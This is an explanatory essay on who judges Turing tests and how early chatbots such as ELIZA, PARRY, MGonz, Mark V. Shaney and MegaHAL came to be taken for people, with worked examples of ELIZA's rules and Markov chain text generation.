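# Adversarial Judges and Average Judges in Tests of Machine Intelligence

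## What is the Turing test, and whom did Turing want as the judge?

The Turing test measures machine intelligence through typed conversation. A judge exchanges messages with unseen parties, one of which may be a computer program, and tries to tell the program from a person. If judges are wrong often enough, the program passes. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as the "imitation game", and people have run practical versions of it since the early 1990s.

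The result of a Turing test depends on the judge as well as the program. A program that fools a bored volunteer may be caught within three questions by someone who builds chatbots for a living. Turing made only a few remarks about whom he wanted as the judge, and he made them at different times about slightly different games, so this section describes the games first.

### The game of 1950

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a parlour game for three people, a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must decide at the end of the game which is the man and which is the woman. They communicate by teleprinter (a pair of linked typewriters), so the interrogator can't hear their voices. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. If asked about his hair, for example, he may describe a woman's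 haircut of the day. The woman tries to help the interrogator, but saying that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can say the same.

Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would misjudge as often as before. He proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". On the usual reading, the other hidden player can now be any human, and the interrogator must identify the machine. Later writers mostly call the interrogator the judge. The hidden players are called witnesses, a word Turing used himself.

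The judge and the witnesses communicate only in text. The judge cannot see, hear or touch the witnesses or demand practical demonstrations, so a witness may boast of its strength without having to prove it. Turing's sample questions range widely. The judge asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines, saying it has no gift for poetry), sets a small chess problem, and asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. The error looks deliberate, since a witness that added instantly and perfectly would reveal that it was a machine.

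Another of Turing's sample dialogues, which the philosopher Jack Copeland reprints in *How Did Alan Turing Propose to Test Whether a Computer Can Think?*, is closer to a cross-examination. The judge asks why a sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, and the witness replies that "spring" would not scan. The judge suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The judge then tries to trap the witness by bringing up Mr Pickwick and Christmas, which is a winter's day. The judge needs no knowledge of computers for this exchange, but does need to listen to the answers and challenge them.

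The 1950 rules set no level of skill for this judge. Turing specified only that the interrogator "may be of either sex".

### One witness or two

In the three-party test just described, the judge talks to one human and one machine and says which is the human. In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single witness and says whether it is human or machine. Turing used both forms. He had already described a chess version in a 1948 report, which Diane Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, treats as the first imitation game. In this version, the judge plays against either a person or a "paper machine", a program that a human works through by hand. Chess suited the purpose because players can send their moves as text, as *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) points out. Turing wanted both the judge and the human opponent to be rather poor players, and reported that the judge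 might find it hard to tell which opponent they were playing.

A three-party test is usually scored by its win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human, and chance is 50%. A two-party test is usually scored by its pass rate, the share of games in which the judge calls the witness human. The pass rate has no fixed chance level because it depends on how readily the judge calls a witness a machine.

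According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing warned in 1952 that judges of a single witness might declare it a machine every time, "without proper consideration", to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. Such judges would fail every human as well as every machine, while an overly trusting judge would pass everyone. A machine's pass rate therefore means little unless we know how often the same judges pass humans. In the three-party test, the judge knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine, so blanket suspicion doesn't help. A judge who always accuses witness X will be right half the time if chance decides which witness is X.

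The three-party form also lets the judge ask the human and the machine the same question and compare their replies, so the machine has to seem more human than an actual person. With only one witness, a strange reply might come from a strange person, and the judge has no other reply to compare it with.

A simple calculation gives a rough size for the benefit of judging witnesses in pairs, with the same machine and an equally perceptive judge. Suppose the judge's impression of each witness's humanness is a single number. These numbers follow a bell curve for humans and another of the same width for the machine, and the human average is one standard deviation higher. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve below z. A judge who sees one witness at a time, half of them machines, does best to set the cutoff midway between the averages, and is right in Φ(1/2), or about 69%, of games. A judge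 who sees a human and a machine together picks the one with the higher number as the human. The difference between the two numbers has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single number, so this judge is right in Φ(1/√2), or about 76%, of games.

The advantage assumes that each witness gets as much questioning in the pair as alone. If the judge must split five minutes between them, the advantage shrinks. If we assume for simplicity that the gap between the averages grows with the square root of questioning time, the loss exactly cancels the gain, and the judge is left with only the known base rate and the chance to try one question on both witnesses. Any comparison of results from the two forms therefore needs to account for how long the judge had with each witness.

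### A forecast that became a pass mark

The 1950 paper's best-known phrase about the judge, "an average interrogator", appears later in the paper, in a prediction. Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play well enough that such an interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes, so the machine would fool the judge in at least three games out of ten. He presented this as a conjecture and defended conjectures because they suggest useful lines of research.

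Many later readers mistook the numbers in Turing's prediction for rules of the test. The 2014 claim that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test rested on its having fooled 33% of the judges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test*, the percentage, the length of the conversation and the number of exchanges are all adjustable, and Turing fixed them only in his prediction for the year 2000. He did not specify how long the game itself should last or how many games to play. A pass mark of 70% would also be odd. A judge who is right seven times in ten is doing well above chance, so a machine could "pass" even though its judges usually identified it.

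Turing's 1950 rules come closest to setting a pass mark when they compare the machine with the man in the parlour game. On one reading, if judges mistake the man for the woman in 40 games out of 100, the machine also has to fool them in 40. This standard depends on the judges, since sharper ones will presumably catch more of the men as well as more of the machines. Other commentators set the pass mark at chance. Turing's text is unclear on this point, so organisers of real tests have had to choose a standard.

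The word "average" is also part of the forecast. Turing was predicting how well a typical judge would do, which does not bar a better judge from playing. The only explicit rule he gave about who should judge comes from a radio broadcast.

### The jury of 1952

*Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952) is a BBC discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, chaired by the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In this version of the test, a jury replaces the lone interrogator. Each juror questions one hidden witness, the jury judges "quite a number of times", and sometimes the witness is a man. To pass, the machine must fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury.

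Turing's clearest statement on who should judge is that the jurors "should not be expert about machines". This fits his 1948 remark that intelligence is partly an "emotional concept" that depends on the observer as well as the thing observed. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) grants that a non-specialist judge makes the test somewhat easier for the machine.

However, Turing let these inexpert jurors ask whatever they liked. *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Proudfoot's article for IEEE Spectrum, recounts that when the other speakers asked him for details, he said the judge could ask "anything". He added that the questions need not really be questions, any more than they are in a law court, where a barrister's questions are often accusations or provocations. The machine, in turn, may use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man. It may deny being a computer, pause before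 a sum and get it slightly wrong, or pretend to be a foreigner who cannot follow local references.

Commentators disagree about how much freedom the judge has. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the test as disallowing the tricky questions that computer scientists use to unmask chatbots. Its example states that John Wilkes Booth shot Abraham Lincoln because he was defenseless, and asks who was defenseless. Grammatically, "he" could refer to either man, so choosing Lincoln requires understanding the situation. A ban on such questions is hard to reconcile with "Anything", or with Copeland's description of a judge who may be as penetrating as he or she likes. Perhaps jurors who know nothing about computers would not think to ask them, but that would reflect the limits of their knowledge rather than a rule about what they may say.

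Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, argues that Turing meant to admit only machines that had learned to converse, and to exclude programs built specifically to pass. His evidence includes a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it automatically produced a structure its makers had intended. If Gonçalves is right, an ordinary judge was a safer choice than it now seems, since the entry rules would already have excluded the programs that rely on tricks, which experts are good at spotting. But Turing was discussing how to teach machines, and he never made the remark a rule of the game. Organisers who accept any program cannot count on entry rules to protect an ordinary judge from such tricks.

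In the same broadcast, Turing said he thought a machine would need "at least 100 years" before it stood any chance with "no questions barred", in Newman's phrase. That means 2052 or later, whereas his 1950 forecast was for about 2000. Copeland uses the later date to reject the common belief that Turing expected machines to pass by the end of the century. The two statements can be consistent if the 1950 forecast was about fooling an average judge three times in ten after five minutes and the later one was about holding up under unlimited questioning. Turing may also have just grown more cautious in two years. The first reading seems more natural, and it implies that Turing expected at least fifty years between success in a short game with an average judge and success in the full test.

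### What makes a judge adversarial

Advocates of an adversarial judge start from that gap and argue that a machine's success is good evidence of intelligence only if someone able to expose the machine was trying to. An average judge, a typical member of the public with no special knowledge of machines, may miss obvious clues, and a pass is then better evidence about the judge's attention than about the program. An adversarial judge has to meet five conditions, most of which Turing would have accepted.

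1. The judge knows that a machine may be present. Turing's judges always do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this its reply to people who call the test too easy because simple programs have impressed "ordinary observers": the program has to survive questions from someone who knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine. An unsuspecting judge, who has heard nothing about machines, has little reason to put an odd reply down to anything but an odd person.

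2. The judge is trying to find the machine. Turing made this the whole object of the game, and had the human witness help. A rule cannot supply the motive, though, and a volunteer who understands the object perfectly well may still spend the time on small talk.

3. The judge knows how machines fail. Here the argument departs from Turing's wording, since he asked for jurors who were not expert. How much he meant to exclude is unclear. In 1952 few people had ever worked with a computer, so the phrase ruled out his own colleagues and hardly anyone else. Someone who chats with language models every day is no expert in that sense, yet may have a fair idea of where they go wrong.

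4. The judge may ask anything. Turing agreed in so many words. A contest that confines the conversation to one topic, or forbids trick questions, gives this up.

5. The judge has enough time. The five minutes belong to the forecast, and Turing's rules contain no limit. A skilled judge with a short clock may get through only a handful of exchanges, too few to follow up a suspicion.

The real disagreement with Turing is therefore over the third condition. Most of the well-known cases in which a program passed for a person fail at least one other condition too, though they seldom fail all five. In some, nobody had told the person that they might be talking to a machine. In others, the judges knew this and were trying to detect one, but they had only a few minutes and didn't know what to ask.

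## How did ELIZA and other early chatbots come to be taken for people?

ELIZA was the first program widely known for holding a typed conversation in everyday English. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote it in the mid-1960s. The evidence that this simple program passed for a person is weaker than its fame suggests, although writers on the Turing test still cite it as proof that a trivial program can. The best-known people who mistook an early chatbot for a human did not know they might be talking to a machine.

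### How ELIZA worked

Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA's whole method and printed the rules in an appendix. The program takes its keywords and replies from a separate file called the script. The script that made it famous, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by reflecting their own words back to them.

The program scans the user's sentence from left to right for keywords. The largest set Weizenbaum had tried contained only about 50. Each keyword has a rank, and the highest-ranked one in the sentence determines the reply. "Everybody" outranks "I", for example, because Weizenbaum thought that people who complain about everybody usually have someone specific in mind. While scanning, the program also swaps first and second person, so "my" becomes "your" and "you" becomes "I". It then compares the altered sentence with the top keyword's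 list of patterns. Weizenbaum called these patterns decomposition rules because a matching pattern also splits the sentence into numbered pieces. Finally, a reassembly rule combines some of the pieces with stock words to make a reply.

If the user types "I think my brother hates me", the sentence becomes YOU THINK YOUR BROTHER HATES YOU after the swaps. In the DOCTOR script "my" has rank 2 and "I" has rank 0, so the program uses the rules for "my". The first pattern matches "your" followed at any distance by a word that the script labels as family, such as "brother". It splits the sentence into five pieces, which are YOU THINK, YOUR, an empty gap, BROTHER and HATES YOU. The pattern has four reassembly rules, which the program uses in turn. The first ignores the pieces and prints TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY. The second prints WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY and adds the fifth piece. A user who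 had already typed one sentence about "my mother" would therefore get the reply WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY HATES YOU, which looks like a shrewd question from someone who has been listening, although the program only copied two words onto the end of a fixed phrase.

Whenever "my" is the winning keyword, the program also stores a reworded copy of the sentence. If the user later types something without a keyword, such as "It rained all day", the program may print EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR BROTHER HATES YOU. If it has nothing stored, it prints one of four fixed remarks, such as PLEASE GO ON. ELIZA keeps nothing else that the user has typed.

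Weizenbaum's much-reprinted sample conversation between ELIZA and a woman whose boyfriend "made me come here" reads like connected talk, though every ELIZA reply except the last depends only on the line before it. Weizenbaum (1967) pointed this out himself in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*. ELIZA's replies are genuine. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how a team got the original code running again after some sixty years and found that its replies matched the published text in all but two places. The woman's lines are less certain, because Berry and Ciston (2024), who study the program's history, found earlier versions in the MIT archive with different wording and concluded that someone had tidied up the conversation before publication. The conversation is a good demonstration of how ELIZA worked, but it isn't a record of somebody being fooled.

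### Why Weizenbaum chose a therapist

In most conversations, people would have noticed within a few lines that ELIZA had no knowledge of the world. Weizenbaum picked the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one party can pretend to know almost nothing about it. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the request has some purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats.

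Weizenbaum stressed that the patient makes this assumption, whether or not it is true. Users credited the program with background knowledge and insight, and interpreted its replies accordingly. They made excuses for odd replies, but when the excuses piled up or contradicted each other, their impression of the program could collapse, much as it does when we decide that an acquaintance isn't as clever as we had thought.

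People have this habit when they talk to each other, too. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, a history of the program, reports that Weizenbaum compared ELIZA to cocktail-party talk, where people who haven't quite followed a remark still manage a suitable answer and the conversation carries on. In the 1950s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had people ask a "counsellor" yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The answers were random, but the people, who didn't know this, made sense of them and often felt that they knew what the counsellor had in mind.

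Weizenbaum's subjects also received instructions that made the conversation easier for ELIZA to handle. Before a first conversation, they were told to imagine a problem of the kind people take to a psychiatrist, pretend to be talking to one, and never step out of the role. Weizenbaum found it "remarkable" how quickly the replies deteriorated when someone did. Unlike a judge in Turing's game, who may ask anything, these subjects had agreed to say only the kind of thing the script could handle.

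### Three questions that would have exposed ELIZA

Anyone free to drop the role could have caught ELIZA in a line or two. The replies in these examples follow from the rules in Weizenbaum's published script. (The examples have no question marks because the MIT system treated a question mark as a command to delete the line.)

If a judge asks ELIZA "What day comes after Tuesday", the only keyword it finds is "what". The rule for that keyword discards the rest of the sentence, so ELIZA replies WHY DO YOU ASK. If the judge repeats the question, it replies DOES THAT QUESTION INTEREST YOU. A real therapist might dodge once or twice, but would surely say "Wednesday" in the end. ELIZA has no information about days of the week, so if the judge keeps asking, it goes through its nine dodges and then starts again from the first.

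Turing allowed judges to make remarks as well as ask questions, and a nonsensical remark exposes ELIZA even faster. "I am Tuesday divided by soup" would produce IS IT BECAUSE YOU ARE TUESDAY DIVIDED BY SOUP THAT YOU CAME TO ME, since the pattern accepts any words after "I am".

The third example, "Which of my parents did I just tell you about", tests memory. ELIZA has no record of the conversation that it could search. It would pick out "my", take everything after it and print YOUR PARENTS DID YOU JUST TELL I ABOUT. The reply is ungrammatical because the program always turns "you" into "I", even where English needs "me".

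The most obvious question, "Are you a computer", is a poor way to expose ELIZA. "Computer" has rank 50, the highest in the script, so the program gives a reply such as DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU, which one might expect from a therapist.

None of these questions requires technical knowledge. The judge only has to want to catch a machine and be free to try. People who are looking for a machine seldom have trouble identifying ELIZA. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) reports an experiment in which people who only read transcripts identified it as a machine 88% of the time.

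### Who mistook ELIZA for a person?

Weizenbaum's evidence that ELIZA fooled people is a single sentence in his 1966 paper. Some subjects, he wrote, "have been very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He didn't say how many there were or what they had heard about the program beforehand.

Weizenbaum proposed experiments in which subjects would have reason to believe that a human was typing in another room, but he never carried them out. He also asked what role the initial instructions would play. Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA for this kind of research, into how people interpret what a machine types, and never meant it as a chatbot.

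In a study published in 1967, Michael McGuire, Stephen Lorch and Gardner Quarton of Massachusetts General Hospital had subjects talk to ELIZA running a different script. They were mainly interested in conversation, and using a program held one side of it constant, which made the other side easier to study. They complained that the plausible replies kept starting arguments about whether the computer was intelligent, which distracted from the research. Some of the original printouts survive among Garfinkel's papers, and Shrager reports that the recovered script reproduces those conversations exactly. The printouts are better evidence of how people talked to ELIZA than the polished sample in the 1966 paper, but they can't show on their own whether the person typing believed a human was replying.

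The most famous story about ELIZA concerns Weizenbaum's secretary, who typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. *Can Machines Talk?* (Shah, Warwick and colleagues, 2016) cites the philosopher Ned Block, who used her as an example of how well ELIZA fooled people. But she had watched Weizenbaum work on the program for a long time, and he wrote that "of course, she knew she was talking to a machine". Weizenbaum took her request as a sign of how well ELIZA kept up the illusion of understanding. It may have been, but she could also have wanted privacy without feeling understood, as people do when they write in a diary.

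People usually cite her story as an example of the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a simple program with understanding or feeling. This differs from mistaking a program for a person. Someone can feel understood by a program while knowing what it is, or can take a program for a human and find it stupid and rude.

A vice president of Bolt Beranek and Newman, a technology company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, mistook a version of DOCTOR for Daniel Bobrow, a computer scientist there. Bobrow told the story in *A Turing Test Passed*. The vice president came in one Saturday morning hoping to use a computer for a sales demonstration. A programmer had got DOCTOR running and left a note telling users to type their messages into the teletype and end each one with a period. The vice president assumed that the teletype was connected to the one in Bobrow's home. He typed that he might be able to make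 some additional sales, and the program asked why he wasn't sure. He typed that this was ridiculous, and the program asked what he meant by that. Finally he asked to be phoned but forgot the period, so the program kept waiting for the end of his message. Furious at the silence, he phoned Bobrow, woke him up and demanded to know why he was being so snotty. Bobrow needed some time to convince him that he had been arguing with a computer.

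Bobrow described this as one of the first times a computer was known to have passed Turing's test. But it is a single anecdote, and the vice president was not judging whether he was talking to a person or a machine. The note and his own habits had already led him to believe that Bobrow was at the other end, so he took every strange reply as rudeness on Bobrow's part.

### PARRY and the psychiatrists

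A more careful study followed in 1972 with PARRY, a program that simulated a man with paranoid delusions. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, who had earlier advised Weizenbaum, built it with colleagues at Stanford. PARRY was more elaborate than ELIZA. It tracked levels of simulated fear, anger and mistrust, which rose when the interviewer touched on a sensitive subject and affected what it typed next. Like ELIZA's therapist role, the paranoid role hid many of the program's limitations, because psychiatrists see evasion, changes of subject and unexplained hostility as symptoms in a paranoid patient.

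In the first stage, eight psychiatrists each interviewed two patients by teletype, one human and one PARRY. Half of them interviewed PARRY first. A computer held each message and then typed it out at a steady pace, so that typing rhythm could not reveal which patient was human. The interviews with the human patients lasted 30 to 40 minutes. Only three human patients took part, and one of them did six of the eight interviews, so the comparison relied mostly on one person.

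The psychiatrists had to rate how paranoid each patient was, and nobody had told them that one of the patients might be a program. They had plenty of time, could ask whatever they liked and knew a great deal about paranoia, but as unsuspecting judges they used that expertise to make a diagnosis.

Colby's team raised the question of machines only later, when they sent transcripts of the interviews by post to other psychiatrists, told them that one patient in each pair was a program, and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) were right. The team then did the same with computer scientists, who might be expected to recognise a program. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48%) were right.

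Both groups did no better than chance, although they knew about the program and were trying to find it. They could only read transcripts of interviews conducted by other people, who had designed their questions to bring out symptoms. Nobody had asked PARRY anything like what day comes after Tuesday. The computer scientists may well have known which questions would give a program away, but they had no chance to ask them.

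In 1979 a team including Jon Heiser and Colby again had psychiatrists try to tell a real patient from PARRY. According to Shah and colleagues, the psychiatrists were right five times and wrong five times. Ten judgments are too few to show much, since judges who could spot the program 70% of the time would still have about a 15% chance of getting five or fewer right. If we take the result at face value, though, knowing about the program was not enough to catch it. These judges were experts on patients, and the symptoms they had learned to recognise could also explain PARRY's bad answers.

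### Strangers online

Mark Humphrys, then a computer science student at University College Dublin, saw how people responded to a chatbot both when they had been warned about it and when they hadn't. *How my program passed the Turing Test* (Humphrys, 2008) recounts that he wrote a version of ELIZA in 1987, replacing the sympathetic therapist with an abusive and unpredictable character. Fellow students enjoyed it, but they knew it was a program. In February 1989 he connected it, under the name MGonz, to his account on BITNET, a network that linked universities around the world, so that it replied to anyone who sent him a message while he was away.

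Some of Humphrys's friends still knew about the program in advance and treated it as a toy. One of them broke off to compliment him on it. Several people who came across it without warning gave up almost immediately. Then, on 2 May 1989, a stranger at Drake University in Iowa sent a message and stayed for an hour and a half, getting steadily angrier.

MGonz was as simple as ELIZA and had even less memory, since each reply depended only on the latest message. When the stranger typed "new", MGonz replied that Paris was a beautiful city, because Humphrys had put "new" on a list of holiday words. Insults, like a therapist's questions, don't have to answer what the other person said. They also make that person want to retaliate, and the stranger spent much of the conversation defending his sex life.

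The man chatting with MGonz had enough evidence to recognize it as a program. He complained about the repetition, asked whether two people were using the account, and suggested that Humphrys had stored his silly sayings on special keys. He even told MGonz that it sounded like a robot that repeated everything, but this seems to have been another insult, and he never tested the idea. Luck also helped keep him fooled, since none of MGonz's stock replies that openly mention being a computer came up.

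Humphrys says that the conversation counts as a pass only on some definitions of the test, and that surprise was crucial. It is also the one success he picked out from a number of encounters, most of them short. Still, the stranger had 90 minutes, rather than the five in Turing's forecast, and could type anything he liked. The extra time did not help him recognize MGonz as a program, because he spent it trying to win an argument with what he thought was a person.

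In 1962, before ELIZA, Weizenbaum sarcastically proposed a way to score programs designed to look intelligent. As Shrager recounts, the score was the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by the time they took to catch on. The same program would therefore score higher with less suspicious observers.

People who mistake a chatbot for a person need not be naive about computers. Block wrote that how easily we are fooled depends partly on how suspicious we are and how sophisticated we are about machines. The psychologist Robert Epstein was about as sophisticated about machines as anyone. He had directed the first contests for the Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on the Turing test, and he later co-edited the book in which Humphrys told his story. Yet in 2007 he admitted in *Scientific American Mind* that he had spent months exchanging affectionate emails with a chatbot he met through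 a dating site.

Epstein believed he was writing to a woman in Russia, which seemed to explain her clumsy English and her habit of not quite answering his questions. He knew very well how chatbots fail, but he was looking for a girlfriend and had no reason to check whether she was a chatbot. Once he became suspicious, he found out with one message, by sending a string of random letters and receiving another friendly email in reply.

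## How can a Markov chain pass for a human writer?

ELIZA's replies depended on phrases that Weizenbaum had written for it, but a Markov chain can use any text that people have written to produce new text one word at a time. The result can look like the work of a careless or eccentric person. In the 1980s a program of this kind posted messages to a public discussion group, and in the 1990s another chatted with thousands of people on the web.

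### Choosing the next word

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each step depends only on a fixed number of steps just before it. In a chain over words, that number, k, is the number of preceding words that affect the choice of the next one. The program finds every place where the last k words of its output occur in the source text and picks at random from the words that follow them there. If s stands for the last k words, the probability that the next word is w is a ratio of two counts:

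P(w | s) = (number of times w follows s in the source) / (number of times any word follows s in the source)

Suppose the whole source text is "My aunt left the house to her cat. The cat left the house in the rain. The rain ruined the house in a week." Let k = 2, ignore capital letters, and treat a word with a full stop attached as different from the same word without one.

The pair "the house" occurs three times, followed once by "to" and twice by "in", so P(to | the house) = 1/3 and P(in | the house) = 2/3. "House in" occurs twice, followed once by "the" and once by "a", so each has probability 1/2. Every other pair within these sentences has only one possible successor.

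If the program starts with "My aunt" and stops at the first full stop, it must continue with "left the house". It then has a 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 chance of ending with "in the rain". "My aunt left the house in the rain" is a good sentence that appears nowhere in the source. The other two endings, "to her cat" and "in a week", each have a 1/3 chance too.

The same three endings are equally likely if the program starts with "The cat", so a third of the time it writes "The cat left the house to her cat". Every run of three words in that sentence comes from the source, and none looks odd. To notice that a cat has left property to its own cat, the reader has to connect the end of the sentence with the beginning. The program never makes that connection, because its choice of "to" depends only on the previous two words, "the house".

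Output from a chain with k = 2 therefore reads well over three or four words but drifts off topic over a paragraph. A larger k makes the output more coherent, but too large a k makes the program copy its source. With k = 4, it can only repeat the three source sentences exactly, because no run of four words in them has more than one successor. A longer source text allows a larger k before this happens, but most long runs of words occur only once even in a whole book, so a chain with a large k still mostly copies.

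Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories used the method in the 1940s with letters instead of words. To do it by hand, you search a book for the last two letters you wrote, write down the letter that follows them, and repeat with another book. A sample reprinted in Scientific American begins IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT, which looks vaguely like English but contains few English words. A chain over whole words avoids that problem because it prints only words that somebody wrote.

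### Why readers make sense of it

Dewdney (1989), in *A potpourri of programmed prose and prosody*, gave samples from a Bell Laboratories program that used word pairs in this way. After processing an elementary chemistry textbook, it produced the instruction "Tie a damp cloth to one end of a solid or liquid". After processing a mathematics book, it described a giant-size bottle that "is a three-digit number". Dewdney estimated that about half of the program's sentences were grammatical, and he compared the overall effect to what an inattentive student remembers after studying late at night.

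Someone skimming can easily take such sentences for clumsy writing and fill in the missing meaning, as ELIZA's users did. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1996) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Shieber's remark that people are easily fooled into "reading structure into chaos, reading meaning into nonsense".

People also publish prose that is hard to tell from nonsense. Hutchens borrows a puzzle from Douglas Hofstadter, who printed a sentence written by a program next to one from an art journal and asked which was which. The human sentence begins "Blurting may be considered as the reciprocal substitution of semiotic material".

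The choice of source text matters for the same reason. One of the Bell Laboratories program's longest works was a 20-page commentary on the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard. A University of Washington course page shows output from a two-word chain built from a 90,000-word philosophical essay, including the sentence "We are witnessing the end of the negative form". Readers who don't expect to follow every step of an argument are slow to notice when a text has no argument. Nonsense generated from the chemistry textbook is easier to notice, because most people know that a cloth can't be tied to the end of a liquid.

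### Mark V. Shaney

Bruce Ellis wrote the Bell Laboratories program, Mark V. Shaney (a pun on "Markov chain"), using an idea of his colleague Don P. Mitchell. In 1984 it began posting to net.singles, a group on Usenet (a network of text discussion groups) where scientists, engineers, programmers and students discussed dating, makeup and relationships. Its source text was other people's posts, so it always wrote about the group's subjects in the group's vocabulary.

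In one post Shaney reported that at a recent conference "I spent an interesting evening with a grain of salt". The sentence probably joins two posts at the words "with a", one about spending an evening with someone and the other advising readers to take a claim with a grain of salt. The program chose the next word based only on "with a", so it could continue with text from either post. The result is accidentally funny, and a reader could easily credit the author with a dry sense of humour.

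The number of people who took Shaney for a human is unknown. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) quotes an account in which "many readers" were fooled, but the account gives no figure. Dewdney, writing about five years after the posts, was more cautious, suggesting that "a few may even have thought" Shaney was a real person, a tortured schizophrenic looking for company. He also gave no number and did not report how long anyone believed it.

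The other reactions in Dewdney's column count against the legend. Serious users of the group suspected satire and demanded that someone "pull the plug". Others guessed, without any warning, that the author might be a program, and asked almost admiringly whether this was a secret artificial intelligence project. Dewdney thought Shaney probably fell short if the aim was to pass for a sane person.

So Shaney did rather badly with unsuspecting judges, who are usually the easiest to fool. One reason may be that it wrote whole paragraphs that had to make sense on their own, while ELIZA printed a line at a time and let the user do most of the talking. On the other hand, readers of net.singles didn't have to decide whether Shaney was human. Anyone baffled by a post could skip it, and those who did left no record of what they thought.

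Language Log also questions whether the program drew words from raw counts, as in the example above. Language models of the time commonly used Good–Turing estimates, named partly after Alan Turing, which reserve some probability for combinations that never occur in the source. However, Dewdney describes a plain frequency table, and either version would have only two words of context.

### MegaHAL and its keywords

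A plain Markov chain is bad at conversation because its output has almost nothing to do with what the other person typed. Jason Hutchens, of the University of Western Australia, tried to fix this with MegaHAL, which he entered in the Loebner Prize contest. *Introducing MegaHAL* (Hutchens and Alder, 1998) describes the version he entered that year.

MegaHAL first picks keywords from the user's message. It drops very common words such as "the" and changes some of the others, so that "my" becomes "your" and "why" becomes "because". It then builds a sentence outwards from a keyword, using one Markov chain to add words after it and a second, trained in reverse, to add words before it. Both chains use two words of context. (Hutchens and Alder call them fourth-order models because they count the spaces and punctuation between words as separate symbols.)

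The program can generate hundreds of candidate replies in a second, and it prints the one with the most surprising keywords. The surprise of a keyword w in context s is I(w | s) = −log₂ P(w | s), so a keyword that had a 1 in 2 chance of coming next scores 1 bit, and one that had a 1 in 64 chance scores 6. This rule favours original replies. Hutchens wanted these because he had read the transcripts of earlier contests and concluded that programs most often revealed they were programs by repeating themselves word for word. Finally, MegaHAL adds the user's message to its source text.

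This last step can look like learning. One user typed that Roentgen discovered the X-rays and later asked who discovered them. MegaHAL replied ROENTGEN DISCOVERED THE X-RAYS. The question had supplied the keywords, and the reverse chain only had to find a word that had come before them. Most replies were much worse. When a user asked about one of the program's odder remarks, its reply was a question about whether the user had learned anything since they last spoke.

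Thousands of people had tried an early version of MegaHAL on the web by April 1996. Hutchens and Alder report that some felt personally insulted. A user named Forrest was furious when the program quoted the screenplay of *Forrest Gump* at him, presumably because his name was a keyword and the source text included film scripts. Another user predicted that the program would grow into a person of average intellect, by the law of averages. According to Hutchens and Alder, people made such claims because they remembered the replies that happened to fit, even though MegaHAL mostly produced gibberish.

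These users had gone to a web page to talk to a program, and the early version opened with a warning that it was "a bit crazy". Their reactions are good examples of the ELIZA effect, but they aren't evidence that anyone mistook MegaHAL for a human.

Hutchens entered MegaHAL in the 1996 contest expecting it to come last. The "cheating" in his essay's title refers mainly to HeX, a second program that he wrote in a month to show how little the contest demanded. HeX looked first for a stored reply to the user's words, and then for common trick questions, such as sums and nonsense words, for which Hutchens had prepared witty answers. If both failed, HeX had MegaHAL generate a sentence, but used it only if it met criteria such as containing at least two keywords. Otherwise, HeX usually turned the user's sentence into a non sequitur with one of hundreds of templates.

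HeX won the 1996 prize for the best program, but it used its Markov chain only as a fallback, so the win is weak evidence about Markov chains. Hutchens also wrote that, during testing, HeX fooled "several PhD students who knew it was a program". He didn't explain what he meant by fooled, and it may have been only the ELIZA effect again.

### A question that defeats a Markov chain

A judge can catch a Markov chain by asking about something that came up more than k words earlier. Suppose k = 2 and the program continues from whatever the judge typed last. The judge mentions having a parrot named Biscuit, adds that it rained all day, and then types "Tell me what I should call the bird". The program's next word depends only on "the bird", so it can give the right name only by chance.

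The last two words are "the bird", so the program looks up that pair. If the pair occurs ten times in the source text, followed five times by "flew", three times by "sang" and twice by "was", the reply begins with "flew" half the time, "sang" three times in ten and "was" one time in five. These probabilities would be the same if the parrot's name were Admiral, because the program uses only the last two words.

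No choice of source text can get around this, as long as the program doesn't add the judge's messages to it. Suppose the judge picks the parrot's name at random from a list of twenty. The program's chance of answering with any given name doesn't depend on which name the judge picked. These chances add up to at most 1, so on average the program has at most a 1 in 20 chance of giving the right name. If the judge asks a second question like this, with a new random choice, the chance of getting both right is at most 1 in 400. An attentive person would nearly always get both. If k is larger, the judge only has to chat a little longer before asking.

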